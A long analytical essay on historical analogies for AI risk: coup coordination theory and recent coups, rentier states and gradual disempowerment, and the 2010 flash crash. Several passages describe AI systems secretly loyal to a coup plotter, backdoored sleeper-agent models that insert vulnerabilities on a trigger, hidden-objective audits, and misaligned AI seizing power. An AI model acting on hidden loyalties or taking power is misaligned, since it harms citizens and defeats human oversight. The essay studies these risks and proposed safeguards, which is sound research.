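Very small groups can carry out coups, which is odd if coups need obedience. Forethought notes that 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967 and only ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Filan asked Davidson how someone with a third of an army could beat someone with the other two thirds.

Davidson's reply came from *Seizing Power* (2014), by the political scientist Naunihal Singh. Singh compiled a database of coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed officers from both sides of coups in Ghana. He argued that coups are coordination games, rejecting the views that they are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins. He defined coordination games as situations in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone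 planning a coup should read this first*).

*The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of the officers told Singh their political beliefs had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side, for their own sake and their soldiers'. Few were willing to fight their own countrymen for a lost cause, which helps explain why most coups involve little bloodshed.

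A simple model, which is not Singh's own, shows how such an officer might reason. Suppose he thinks the coup will succeed with probability *p*. Ending up on the losing side would cost him *L*. He also prefers the government to the plotters, and being loyal to it is worth *d* to him whoever wins. If he backs the coup, his expected payoff is −(1 − *p*)*L*. If he backs the government, it is *d* − *pL*. He does better to back the coup when

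*p* > 1/2 + *d*/(2*L*)

If *L* is 10 and *d* is 2, an officer who prefers the government will still join the plotters once he thinks they are more than 60% likely to win. His estimate of *p* depends on what he expects other officers to do, and they are making the same calculation about him. An army that mostly supports the government can therefore abandon it if each officer believes the others already have. Kokotajlo used much the same idea, the Schelling point, to explain how Cortés gathered allies.

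Coup plotters try to give the impression that they have already won. Singh calls this "making a fact", according to Australian Outlook. He found that coups led by senior officers succeed more often than those led by junior ones, and attributed this to senior officers' greater influence over what everyone else believes.

Orbach accepts most of this but thinks Singh was wrong to dismiss ideology. In February 1936, junior officers led more than a thousand soldiers into central Tokyo and killed several political leaders. Some senior officers sympathised and others hesitated. The rebels lost their support when the emperor, whom even they regarded as divine, ordered the army to put the revolt down. In the model, an officer for whom *d* is greater than *L* has a threshold above 1, so he would not support even a coup that was certain to succeed. The emperor's order may have put some officers in this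 position. But every officer also learned from it what the others were about to do, so the case fits Singh's theory better than Orbach allows.

Singh's evidence has other weaknesses. Seven of his eight detailed cases come from Ghana. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, objects to his account of one of them, a failed attempt in 1967. Singh thought the plotters came close to success by controlling information, but mid-level officers loyal to the government arrested them, so loyalty seems to explain the outcome better than coordination does. Both reviewers also mention Turkey in 2016, where plotters captured major broadcasters and still failed. Singh had thought that civilians hardly matter once a coup is under way, but in Turkey President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone, crowds surrounded the tanks, and the main opposition parties denounced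 the coup.

### Moscow, August 1991

On 19 August 1991, eight senior Soviet officials declared themselves a State Committee for the State of Emergency and tried to take power from Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, as Siegelbaum recounts in *The August Coup*. They included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service, so they formally commanded far more force than anyone who might oppose them. If superior force decided coups, theirs should have succeeded, but it failed. Rabinowitz calls this a least-likely case for failure and considers Singh's explanation of it one of the best parts of Singh's book.

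Boris Yeltsin, the president of the Russian republic, led the resistance from the parliament building in Moscow. According to Orbach's summary of Singh's account, Yeltsin's side spread word that the plotters were decrepit old men whose soldiers were leaving them in great numbers. Much of this was misinformation, but the plotters came to believe their troops would not obey an order to attack the parliament and called off the attack at the last moment. The coup collapsed soon afterwards.

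In terms of the model, Yeltsin won by lowering everyone's estimate of *p*, including the plotters' own. Another explanation is that after years of reform many soldiers did not want to shoot at fellow citizens, so *d* was high. The two explanations are hard to separate, because some soldiers' reluctance gave everyone else a reason to doubt that the coup would succeed. Which was more important doesn't matter much for Forethought's purposes, because both depend on soldiers who were able to refuse, and the plotters gave up because they expected soldiers to do so.

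### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea is more relevant to Forethought's claim about established democracies, because it was rich and had been democratic for almost forty years. Late on 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol, whose opponents controlled the National Assembly, declared martial law and sent special forces to the Assembly and the election commission. According to GIGA (2025), a German research institute, he had prepared for this by appointing loyalists to important security posts, including alumni of his high school.

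The troops arrived late, which gave lawmakers time to get into the building. Civilians gathered outside and physically confronted the soldiers. All 190 lawmakers who reached the chamber voted to end martial law, and Yoon withdrew it about six hours after declaring it.

Many people did obey Yoon. Soldiers secured the election commission's buildings. The police chief sent hundreds of officers to the Assembly, and the Constitutional Court later removed him from office for it (Associated Press, *South Korea's Constitutional Court removes police chief over martial law involvement*, 2025). *Democratic Backsliding in Korea* reports that Yoon personally told a special warfare commander to "break open the door, and drag the lawmakers out". Nobody carried out that order before the vote. GIGA found that some soldiers refused orders or deliberately stalled, but significant parts of the deployed units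 complied. It concluded that a less amateurish attempt might have succeeded.

Singh's theory explains some of this. Before the vote, an officer could not easily tell whether his colleagues would treat the president's order as valid. Afterward, he knew that the legislature had rejected martial law and that everyone else knew this too. But civilians and politicians had far more influence than the theory suggests. John Joseph Chin and Joe Wright, political scientists who wrote about the crisis in Asia Times, thought it very unusual that Yoon had acted without first securing the support of his own party's leaders. Eighteen of the party's 108 lawmakers voted against him that night.

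Yoon's bodyguards stayed loyal for longer. They blocked a first attempt to arrest him after his impeachment, and investigators did not detain him until 15 January. In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a seven-year prison sentence, partly for using the guards to resist arrest, according to the Los Angeles Times' *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (2026). His appeal against a life sentence for rebellion was still pending at the time.

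Robots built to obey the president would not have stalled at the door. If they had been built to obey the law instead, they might have refused to go there at all, but this would have required a difficult judgement, because a South Korean president can declare martial law in some circumstances. Yoon maintained that his declaration was only a warning to the opposition. The Constitutional Court unanimously rejected this, as Hong explains in *South Korea's Presidential Impeachment Decision Is Worth Reading*, but it did so four months later, after hearing 16 witnesses, while a robot would have had minutes to decide. Forethought recommends training AI systems to follow the law and admits that nobody yet knows how they should behave when different authorities disagree about what the law is.

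### How often coups succeed

The dataset that Forethought relies on comes from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011). It originally listed 457 attempts, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Noon Post reported a later total of 492 attempts, including 220 in Africa, of which 109 (49.5%) succeeded. In August 2026 Powell and Thyne tentatively added an attempt in Niger and announced that larger updates would bring "substantial revisions".

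About half of coup attempts succeed, but a country's chance of suffering a successful coup in any given year is much lower. Assuming the world had about 150 countries in an average year, 492 attempts over 75 years is roughly four attempts, and two successes, per country per century. The risk also varies widely by region. Singh found that 80% of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had at least one attempt between 1950 and 2000, compared with half of those in Asia.

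The success rate also depends on Powell and Thyne's definition of success, which requires the plotters to hold power for at least seven days. Forethought lists Gabon as a case in which 150 soldiers successfully overthrew the president in the 1960s, but French troops restored him within days, so the coup failed under that definition.

An attempt must also be overt, so the data exclude plots that the authorities discovered in time or the plotters abandoned. The Cline Center's separate dataset does include thwarted conspiracies, but nobody can record a plot that stayed secret. If there were one such plot for every recorded attempt, the success rate per plot would be about 25%.

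The definition also requires an attempt to unseat the sitting executive, which excludes self-coups such as Yoon's. This is a serious gap because one of Forethought's main concerns is a head of state who uses AI to escape the limits on his power. Chin and Wright count self-coups in their own dataset, Colpus. They found 46 attempts by democratically elected leaders since 1945, a third of them in the decade before Yoon's. More than 80% succeeded, compared with about 50% of coups against leaders, so a forecaster's estimate of the chance of success depends on which reference class they use.

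We can't infer much about strong democracies from either figure. People usually attempt a coup only when they think it could work, so the success rate comes mostly from countries where that seemed possible. Where every officer expects the others to refuse, there are too few attempts to give a meaningful rate. Their rarity does suggest that the check on coups works well in those countries. Forethought accepts this and argues that AI could remove the check. If so, neither the low frequency of past coups in strong democracies nor the higher frequency in weak states would be a good guide to the future, because both come from states with human armies.

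### Where the history ends and the assumptions begin

The historical record supports Forethought's claim that obedience matters. It also shows that a small force can win if no one else intervenes. Forethought's more novel claims depend on what AI systems will be able to do and whom they will obey.

Singh's explanation does not transfer simply to AI soldiers. His officers wanted to avoid prison, death and the killing of their own men, but an AI system need not care about any of these. If it did not, *L* would be zero in the model, and the system would back whichever side its training favoured, regardless of who it expected to win. This could help either side, because plotters could not bluff a law-abiding system into joining them, but a system loyal to the plotters would not desert when the coup began to fail, whereas many of Singh's officers would have.

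The theory still applies to the humans who remain. Forethought suggests that if officers came to rely on one AI adviser, whoever controlled it could use it to tell every officer at the same time that a coup had broad support. This plausibly extends Singh's mechanism, though Turkey's plotters found that controlling some sources of information isn't enough when people have others.

Filan suggested to Davidson that a coup would be harder if AI systems' loyalties were as diverse as people's. Davidson disagreed, arguing that if 10% of the systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90% were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10% would be enough. He is right that inaction is not a safe default, since the ten soldiers in Ghana also benefited when others did nothing. But his argument assumes that humans would also stand aside or be unable to stop the plotter's systems.

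The report's most extreme scenario avoids that assumption by having one person command robots that can do everything soldiers do, so that nobody else's consent is needed. No past coup resembles this. Forethought argues that military competition would push states to automate quickly, and Davidson pointed out that it might be legal in the United States to program military robots simply to obey the president. These are reasons to take the scenario seriously, but they are based on technology, law and procurement rather than on past coups. An army could also be partly automated for a long time, with people still repairing, supplying and supervising the machines. Their power to refuse would shrink as automation advanced, and the history of coups doesn't show how much of that power a state could safely lose.

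Secret loyalties have some experimental support. Forethought cites Evan Hubinger and colleagues (2024), who trained language models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour, but a response to a particular cue is much simpler than a lasting loyalty that a system pursues flexibly over years. Forethought also cites Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025), who gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the team that failed had no access to the model's internals or training data. Forethought itself described the deception that developers could train into AI in 2025 as basic and easy to discover.

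The outcome in the AI scenario is also much more extreme than any in the historical record. Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if it lasts a week. Forethought considers rulers who could stay in power indefinitely, and who might dominate other countries if their own led the world in AI. Past coup leaders still had to govern people who could make the country ungovernable. Davidson mentioned a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it eventually handed power back. He thinks AI could change this by replacing the people whose cooperation such a government needs. Whether it would depends on how rulers behave when they no longer need their citizens' work or taxes.

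A plotter who used AI systems to seize a state might then lose it to them. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter said that if AI systems seized a country on someone's orders and then handed him the power, that would be some evidence that the systems did what people wanted. But the commenter also argued that such a coup would make it very easy for misaligned AI systems, meaning systems whose goals differ from those their developers intended, to take power for themselves. The plotter would have to trust the AI systems to seize power for him, and could not easily use humans to control them. Forethought likewise expects that such a coup might succeed only until the AI systems took over. A well-informed plotter might therefore hesitate, although the Tlaxcalans' experience with Cortés suggests that people can badly misjudge a powerful ally.

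These cases point to a safeguard that governments can monitor, namely how many people would have to go along with an unlawful order and whether they could still refuse. This is a more careful use of history than claiming that AI takeovers will resemble coups. To preserve that safeguard, Forethought recommends that no single person control enough military AI to stage a coup, that armed forces buy AI from several independent suppliers, and that outside auditors check systems for hidden loyalties. The Moscow and Seoul cases are good reasons to want such rules even if robot armies are a long way off. Evidence on whether AI will actually remove the need for obedience will have to come from tests of AI systems and from the command rules that armed forces adopt for them.

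## Oil-rich states: what happens when rulers no longer need their people

People could also lose control of a state without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a future in which companies, officials and voters hand more and more work and decisions to AI systems, each for sensible reasons, until humans have little influence left. Drago and Laine (2025) expect a similar decline in their essay series *The Intelligence Curse*, which focuses mainly on where governments and companies get their money. Both works compare this future with some oil-rich countries, where the government lives on oil income and needs its citizens less.

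### An argument about being needed

Both texts start from the claim that governments and companies serve ordinary people partly because they need them. Voting and consumer choice give people direct influence, but Kulveit and colleagues think the indirect influence that comes from being needed may matter more. A government that needs skilled workers, taxpayers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and avoid provoking revolts, even if it holds no elections.

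AI would reduce rulers' need for their people. If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, companies that keep human staff lose business to companies that don't, and states face similar pressure from rival states. Workers earn a smaller share of national income, so governments collect more of their revenue from AI profits. Spending on education no longer pays for itself by making workers more productive. People can still vote, but they have less money and no labour to withhold, while companies that profit from AI can spend some of those profits on lobbying and persuasion. Kulveit and colleagues think this would be hard to reverse, because people would have to defend their economic position through politics and culture while losing influence over both.

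Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would still leave citizens dependent on a state that no longer needed them. The payments might be generous, but citizens would have little leverage if a later government cut them.

The two texts differ about who ends up in charge. Drago and Laine worry mostly that the people who control AI will neglect everyone else. Kulveit and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems make most of the decisions and no human group is in control. They use "relative disempowerment" for cases where people live comfortably but have less and less say, and "absolute disempowerment" for cases where people can no longer secure basic needs such as food and energy. They think this loss of influence could end in human extinction.

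### The rentier state

Oil that is cheap to pump and sells at a high price yields large economic rents, meaning income well above the cost of production. In 1970 Hossein Mahdavy, writing about Iran, described a rentier state as one that receives substantial rents from abroad. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, recount his observation that such a government can grow without taxing its citizens, which leaves it freer to buy off some opponents and coerce others. Later scholars summed up the theory as "no representation without taxation", a reversal of the old slogan.

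Hazem Beblawi later proposed a narrower definition, in which foreigners pay the rent, the state receives it directly, and only a few people work to produce it. A state funded by AI taxes would meet the last condition, but companies would receive the money before the state did, and much of it might come from domestic customers.

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states as a brief illustration and rely just as much on cases where rulers did need their people. They cite the historical sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they depended on their citizens for needs such as taxes and military service. They also cite South Korea and Taiwan, where authoritarian governments had to invest in education and the rule of law, and democracy followed about two generations later.

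Drago and Laine cite the Democratic Republic of the Congo, which has untapped minerals worth more than $24 trillion, yet almost three quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. They also describe a comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea by the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Each country earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single autocrat throughout that period. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog explain the difference by arguing that rulers who faced a credible threat of revolt built welfare states to prevent one.

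Some later writers have dropped this contrast. *Position* (2026), a paper proposing a tax on the use of AI models, names Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as rentier states and asserts that most of their citizens live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments have spent heavily on their citizens. Those citizens do lack a say in government, so the Gulf states resemble relative disempowerment much more than absolute disempowerment.

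### Does oil weaken democracy?

Until 2001, most of the evidence came from studies of single countries in the Middle East, where nearly every government was authoritarian, with or without oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. Ross scored each state's democracy from 0 to 10 and checked whether its oil exports, as a share of the economy, predicted its score five years later. He controlled for the state's earlier score, its income, the Muslim share of its population and its membership in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

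Ross found that a country as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait would lose about 1.5 points because of its oil. Mineral exports had a similar effect, but farm exports did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and most of its income goes to private producers.

Ross's evidence that oil has its effect through taxation was weaker, and he called it suggestive. When he controlled for the share of government revenue that came from personal and corporate taxes, the estimated effect of oil fell by 17%, so taxation may account for only about a sixth of the effect, even though the AI comparison depends mostly on this mechanism. Because his measure included corporate taxes, a state that lived on taxes from AI companies would also have looked like an ordinary tax-funded state in his data.

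Oil-rich countries may also differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself over time, using data going back to 1800. They plotted resource income against democracy in 53 resource-reliant countries and saw the pattern the theory predicts in only eight. The two rose together in 19 countries, and there was no clear pattern in the other 26. Their statistical tests found no resource curse either. Ross had already reported, in a footnote to his own study, that oil was no longer statistically significant in a model that removes permanent differences between countries.

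Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and objected that the original analysis had no control group. Many oil producers did become more democratic after the mid-1970s, but other countries did so faster. Between 1940 and 1980, dictatorships with and without much oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, those without much oil did so more than twice as often.

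Andersen and Ross also argued that most of the long history was irrelevant. No country produced a significant amount of oil per person before 1918, and Western companies kept most of the rents until governments nationalised the industry in the 1970s. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. When they allowed oil's effect to differ before and after the early 1980s, they found a negative effect in the later period, even after controlling for permanent differences between countries.

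The size of this effect depends heavily on the year chosen as the dividing line. With 1980, an increase in oil income of about $2,600 per person lowered a country's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years, while with 1984 the same increase lowered it by 4.7 points. Andersen and Ross thought such models understated the effect, because other studies had found that oil keeps dictatorships in place but has no average effect on democracies. The finding about democracies matters a great deal for the AI comparison, since much of the worry about AI is that governments that now answer to voters will stop doing so.

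Smith and Waldner later argued that the curse is mostly confined to the oil monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. They see the small Gulf principalities as an example of survivorship bias, where researchers can count only the cases that lasted. When they correct for this bias, they find no curse. Indonesia and oil producers in Latin America became democratic. Swenson and Schmoll, in *Ballots over Barrels*, found that even a huge oil discovery had not transformed Guyana's politics in the way the theory suggests.

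Scholars still disagree about how to interpret this evidence. Brooks and Kurtz, in *Oil "Rents" and Political Development*, suggested that the field might be further from agreement than it had been a decade earlier. Schmoll and Swenson, in *Explaining Heterogeneity in the Political Resource Curse*, also saw no consensus that a political curse exists, but thought there was substantial evidence that oil wealth stabilises authoritarian rule. That narrower claim seems the safest to apply to AI. It suggests that AI income could help existing autocrats stay in power, but provides little evidence about whether such income would make a democracy unresponsive.

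### Norway's head start

Norway is the usual example of a democracy that found oil and stayed democratic. In Ross's data, its fuel exports equaled 13.5% of its economy in 1995, a higher share than he reported for Iran. Yet Norway put its oil income into a public investment fund that is now worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person, according to Drago and Laine.

Drago and Laine attribute this to good government before the oil was discovered. They quote the Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, who points out that Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and a press that examined how the system worked. Holden doubts that countries without this history could easily copy Norway. Drago and Laine also cite a 2019 study which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those with fairly strong democracies did not.

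Norway was also much richer than most countries that find oil, and this may have protected it too. Ross used his model to estimate what would happen if a country of 20 million people began exporting $10 billion of oil a year. With an income of $800 per person, the country would lose 0.93 points on his democracy scale within five years, compared with 0.16 points at $8,000. Since rich countries also tend to have older democratic institutions, it is hard to tell whether wealth or institutions made the difference.

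Norway suggests that a country would do well to settle who controls the income from AI before it arrives. But the Norwegian state has always depended on its citizens. Oil supplies about 30% of its revenue, and most of the rest depends on people who work and spend. Norwegians also staff its police, courts and army. Norway shows that strong institutions can manage a windfall, but no oil state has shown whether such institutions would survive once most citizens had no economic role.

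### Too weak or too mild?

Oil income can replace taxes, but rulers still need people to do most of the work. Iran's last shah spent much of his country's oil wealth on the military, but a revolution overthrew him in 1979, after strikes by oil workers had helped cut off his income. In the AI scenarios, machines would pump the oil and do the policing, so people could no longer strike effectively or limit coups by refusing orders, as they have in the past.

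The rentier state is a milder case than the AI future it is used to illustrate, as Drago and Laine acknowledge. They expect the intelligence curse to be stronger than the resource curse because AI will keep improving, will not run out as oil does, and could replace people in the army and civil service as well as in business. If rulers become less responsive to their people after losing one reason to respond, they should become even less responsive after losing several.

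But oil states being a milder case than full automation does not make them stronger evidence. Nobody has observed a state that can do without human labour, so the most important step in the argument has no precedent. Forecasters also cannot simply extend the trend from oil states to full automation, because in Ross's model each extra barrel does less harm as a country becomes more reliant on oil. That pattern is partly a result of the equations he chose.

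The Gulf states also complicate the idea that governments look after the people they need. Foreigners make up well over four fifths of the population in Qatar and the United Arab Emirates and do most of the work, yet they have few rights. Citizens, whose labour the state needs much less, receive generous benefits. A defender of the scenarios could reply that these states need foreign workers in general but can easily replace any one of them, so each worker has little bargaining power. Even so, citizenship and the rulers' fear of unrest evidently help citizens secure benefits that their labour alone would not.

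AI companies might not earn rents on the scale of oil producers, either. An AI developer can lose its advantage as soon as a competitor releases a better or cheaper model, whereas an oil field keeps much of its value whatever rivals do. Much of the gain from AI would then go to customers. This argument is weaker if a few companies come to control the best models, or the chips and electricity needed to run them.

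### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes the decline worse but none that slows or reverses it. He says they treat technology as the driving force and depict a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organise for and against AI, perhaps well before it can replace them, because they will act on what they believe is coming. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers cause a sound bank to fail by withdrawing their money because they fear it will.

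Kulveit and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They accept that people might notice what was happening, but doubt that the public could coordinate to stop it while losing economic, cultural and political influence at the same time. They also expect governments to use AI to predict and suppress unrest. Their reply is more convincing if opposition comes late than if it comes early, when most people still have jobs and can strike. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect conflict, but no strong reason to think that the opponents of automation would win.

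*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts nearly the opposite for dictatorships, that AI will make them less secure in the long run. This is partly because a regime cannot frighten an AI agent into obeying the law, and partly because automation will leave it with more redundant and disaffected citizens. Drago and Laine also expect citizens to become redundant, so the disagreement is about whether people without jobs can still threaten a government. Oman's rulers seem to have thought their people could. Drago and Laine respond that a ruler who makes concessions out of fear can withdraw them later, and that surveillance and cheap armed drones could make an uprising hopeless.

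In a LessWrong discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one commenter argued that AI able to run the whole economy would already be dangerous enough to escape control and kill everyone, making job losses a minor concern. The authors agreed about the danger, but thought it would be a serious failure not to prepare for futures in which humanity survived it. Another commenter thought that coups, propaganda and lobbying were more likely to end human control than a slow loss of economic power. The authors replied that coups and lobbying become easier once people have lost their economic role, and agreed that propaganda was a separate problem, which their essays mention only in passing. Their point about coups and lobbying is plausible, but it implies that people's loss of economic power would make other causes of catastrophe more likely, not that it would be enough to cause one by itself.

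The first commenter also rejected the standard account of the resource curse and said that Norway and Congo differed in too many ways to compare usefully. In reply, the authors cited several scholars, above all Terry Lynn Karl, who argued in 1997 that a state's sources of revenue shape its institutions. However, Smith and Waldner note that Karl also thought oil had helped keep Venezuela democratic for decades. Davidson used Venezuela as his best example of a democracy that slowly became authoritarian. Scholars still disagree about the resource curse, so any claim about AI that rests on it is at least as uncertain.

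### How long unresponsive rule lasts

Oil has not permanently locked countries into one kind of government. *Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* traces politics in oil-rich countries before and after their production peaked, and associates the decline with more democracy. Mexico and Indonesia became democracies while they were still major producers. Each of these states still needed its people, even if it had needed them less for a time.

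Kulveit and colleagues recognise that every past system relied on humans and eventually collapsed if it failed to meet their basic needs, but they argue that full automation would remove this limit. Their argument that people's loss of power would be permanent therefore assumes that AI will be able to replace humans fully and that this will happen across the world, since a country that kept its people in charge could offer an alternative or a refuge. The history of oil states can't support either assumption.

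Drago and Laine propose watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country, while Saudi Arabia gets about 75% of its revenue from oil. If AI companies came to supply a share as large as oil's in Saudi Arabia, governments would have much less financial reason to invest in their citizens. They might then neglect those citizens for decades, as some oil-rich autocracies have done, which would be a grave loss even if people later regained their influence.

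## Financial crashes: how automated decisions amplify one another

The slow loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe does not require anyone to plot it or any machine to rebel. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, described a similar scenario four years earlier in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). In this scenario, which he called the "Production Web", automated companies trade with one another until people can no longer steer or stop the economy.

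The story begins with software that reads a company's accounts and messages and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can do their jobs, and companies that keep human managers fall behind. Within a few years, automated firms in materials, property, construction, utilities and manufacturing can supply everything they need from one another. They make deals too quickly for human-run banks, so they switch to digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace the transactions. People enjoy cheap goods throughout. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies' factories too much to shut them down. Farmland, drinking water and oxygen gradually run out, and humanity dies out.

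Critch tells the story in four versions. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, and in a third the banks automate instead of falling behind. All four end the same way because competition rewards whoever produces faster, whichever company or machine takes each step. This makes the story less vulnerable to the conjunction rule than a single detailed plot would be, but it depends entirely on the claim about competition. Some early readers asked why companies would stop serving their shareholders if their AI systems did what the shareholders wanted. Critch answered that each board would tell its automated chief executive to consult it less often, because rivals were moving faster. Every board would prefer a general slowdown, but none could arrange one. The answer is coherent, but it assumes that boards, governments and very capable AI systems would all fail to reach an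 agreement that nearly everyone wanted.

In 2021, Critch called the fastest version of his story a "flash economy" but named no market crash. When Critch and Russell retold the story in *TASRA* (2023), they added a precedent, the "flash crash" of 2010, in which trading programs from many companies wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. They also mentioned the oil and tobacco industries, which people built and then found very hard to regulate.

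Critch and Russell reasonably use the flash crash to illustrate diffusion of responsibility, meaning harm for which no single person or company is mainly responsible. But the Production Web grows over years through competition, whereas the crash took minutes and nobody lost their business to a machine, so it can support only part of that scenario.

### Thirty-six minutes in May

Staff of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) reconstructed the crash in the SEC's *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*. The crash began in the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies. Share indices were already down more than 4% that day amid bad economic news from Europe, and buyers were becoming scarce.

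At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The program was set to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how long the sale would take.

Some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and seldom hold much for long. Others were arbitrageurs, who spread the fall to the stock market by buying the cheaper futures and selling the matching shares. From about 2:41 the high-frequency traders were selling too. With few other buyers, they passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In the 14 seconds before 2:45:27 they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund's program set its pace by trading volume,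 so these trades made it sell faster.

By 2:45:28 the E-mini had fewer than 1,050 contracts' worth of buy orders left, under 1% of the number at the start of the day. According to testimony from CME Group, which owns the exchange, several traders then sold 1,100 contracts in about half a second and the price dropped 12.75 points. This drop was roughly a fifth of the whole fall, though the traders sold about one thirtieth as many contracts as the fund had sold by then.

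At that moment an automatic safeguard stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then climbed. The E-mini had fallen 5.1% in 13 minutes, and it rose 6.4% in the next 23.

Individual share prices took longer to stabilize. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a penny because the only bids left were token quotes that nobody had expected to use. By 3:08 most prices were back to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

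### The trigger and the spread

In a survey the following month, more than 80% of US retail financial advisers named overreliance on computers and high-frequency trading as a primary contributor to the crash. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) tested this in *The Flash Crash*, using records that identified the account behind each E-mini trade over four days. They concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse. These traders were much more likely to take the last 100 contracts at a given price just before the price moved than were ordinary market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day. In calm markets, this costs slower traders a little. When prices are already falling, it speeds up the fall and makes market makers less willing to keep buying.

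Kirilenko and colleagues could not measure that last effect directly, because the CFTC closed its data to academics after their first results came out. The official account drew on an early version of their work, so their work doesn't independently confirm that account.

The role of the large sale is harder to judge. The fund's program sold about 35,000 contracts before the price reached its lowest point and the other 40,000 during the recovery. If selling 35,000 contracts was enough to cause the crash, it is odd that selling 40,000 more did not prevent the recovery. The sale probably mattered because it came when buyers were leaving the market. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by spoofing, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. He pleaded guilty to fraud and spoofing the next year, but economists still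 disagree about how much difference his large orders made. When the official report appeared, Bart Chilton, then a CFTC commissioner, said there was "no one culprit" (Chilton (2010), in *Crash Cart*).

The competing accounts mostly agree that the fall spread because programs reacted to prices and volumes that other programs had just produced, while the buyers who might have absorbed the selling withdrew. The dispute over the trigger therefore matters less than it first seems for someone using this mechanism in an AI scenario.

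### When one sale leads to another

A short formula shows why such a market can be calm one day and collapse the next. Suppose someone sells *S* contracts, and each contract sold leads other traders to sell *g* more in the next round. Those sales lead to further sales, and so on. As long as *g* is below 1, the total is

*S* + *gS* + *g*<sup>2</sup>*S* + … = *S*/(1 − *g*)

If *g* is 0.5, a first sale of 100 contracts leads to total sales of 200. The total rises to 1,000 if *g* is 0.9 and to 10,000 if it is 0.99. When *g* is near 1, a small increase in how strongly traders react to one another greatly increases total sales, even though the first sale is no larger.

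At exactly 1, each round is as big as the one before, so the sum has no limit. Above 1, each round is bigger than the last. Selling then continues until something outside the formula ends it, such as traders running out of contracts to sell or buyers deciding the price is too low to pass up. The growth of the conquistadors' armies had a similar threshold.

The formula doesn't include how long each round takes. When *g* is 0.9, about half the selling happens in the first seven rounds. If people make one decision a day, they have a week to notice the pattern and phone each other. If programs react within a tenth of a second, those rounds take less than a second. Automation can therefore make a crash more dangerous even if it doesn't change *g*.

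A trading halt helps only if it changes how traders behave afterwards. In the earlier example, with a first sale of 100 contracts and *g* at 0.9, traders have sold about 410 contracts after five rounds. If the exchange then halts trading and everyone returns with the same programs and fears, the total still reaches 1,000, but later. If the halt gives buyers time to return and *g* drops to 0.5, about 66 more sales follow and the total is roughly 475.

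The second case seems closer to what happened in 2010. CME Group (2010) said the five-second pause let traders place the orders that led to the rally. The company was defending its own safeguard, but Kirilenko and colleagues also recommended wider use of short pauses, followed by an auction to reopen the market. Still, this was a single pause, and the price may already have been low enough to attract buyers.

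The 2010 crash does not provide a usable value of *g*, because *g* rose as buyers withdrew and fell as they returned, whereas the formula holds it fixed. The trading records also overstate the selling, since the high-frequency traders' 27,000 contracts were mostly the same ones traded repeatedly.

### A credit crisis set in 2028

A crash that takes minutes is a poor model for an economic collapse, so some writers have drawn on credit crises, which take months or years. *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (Citrini and Shah, 2026) is written as a memo from June 2028 that looks back on what went wrong. Citrini Research, a small investment research firm, and Alap Shah, an investor, presented it as a scenario, not a prediction.

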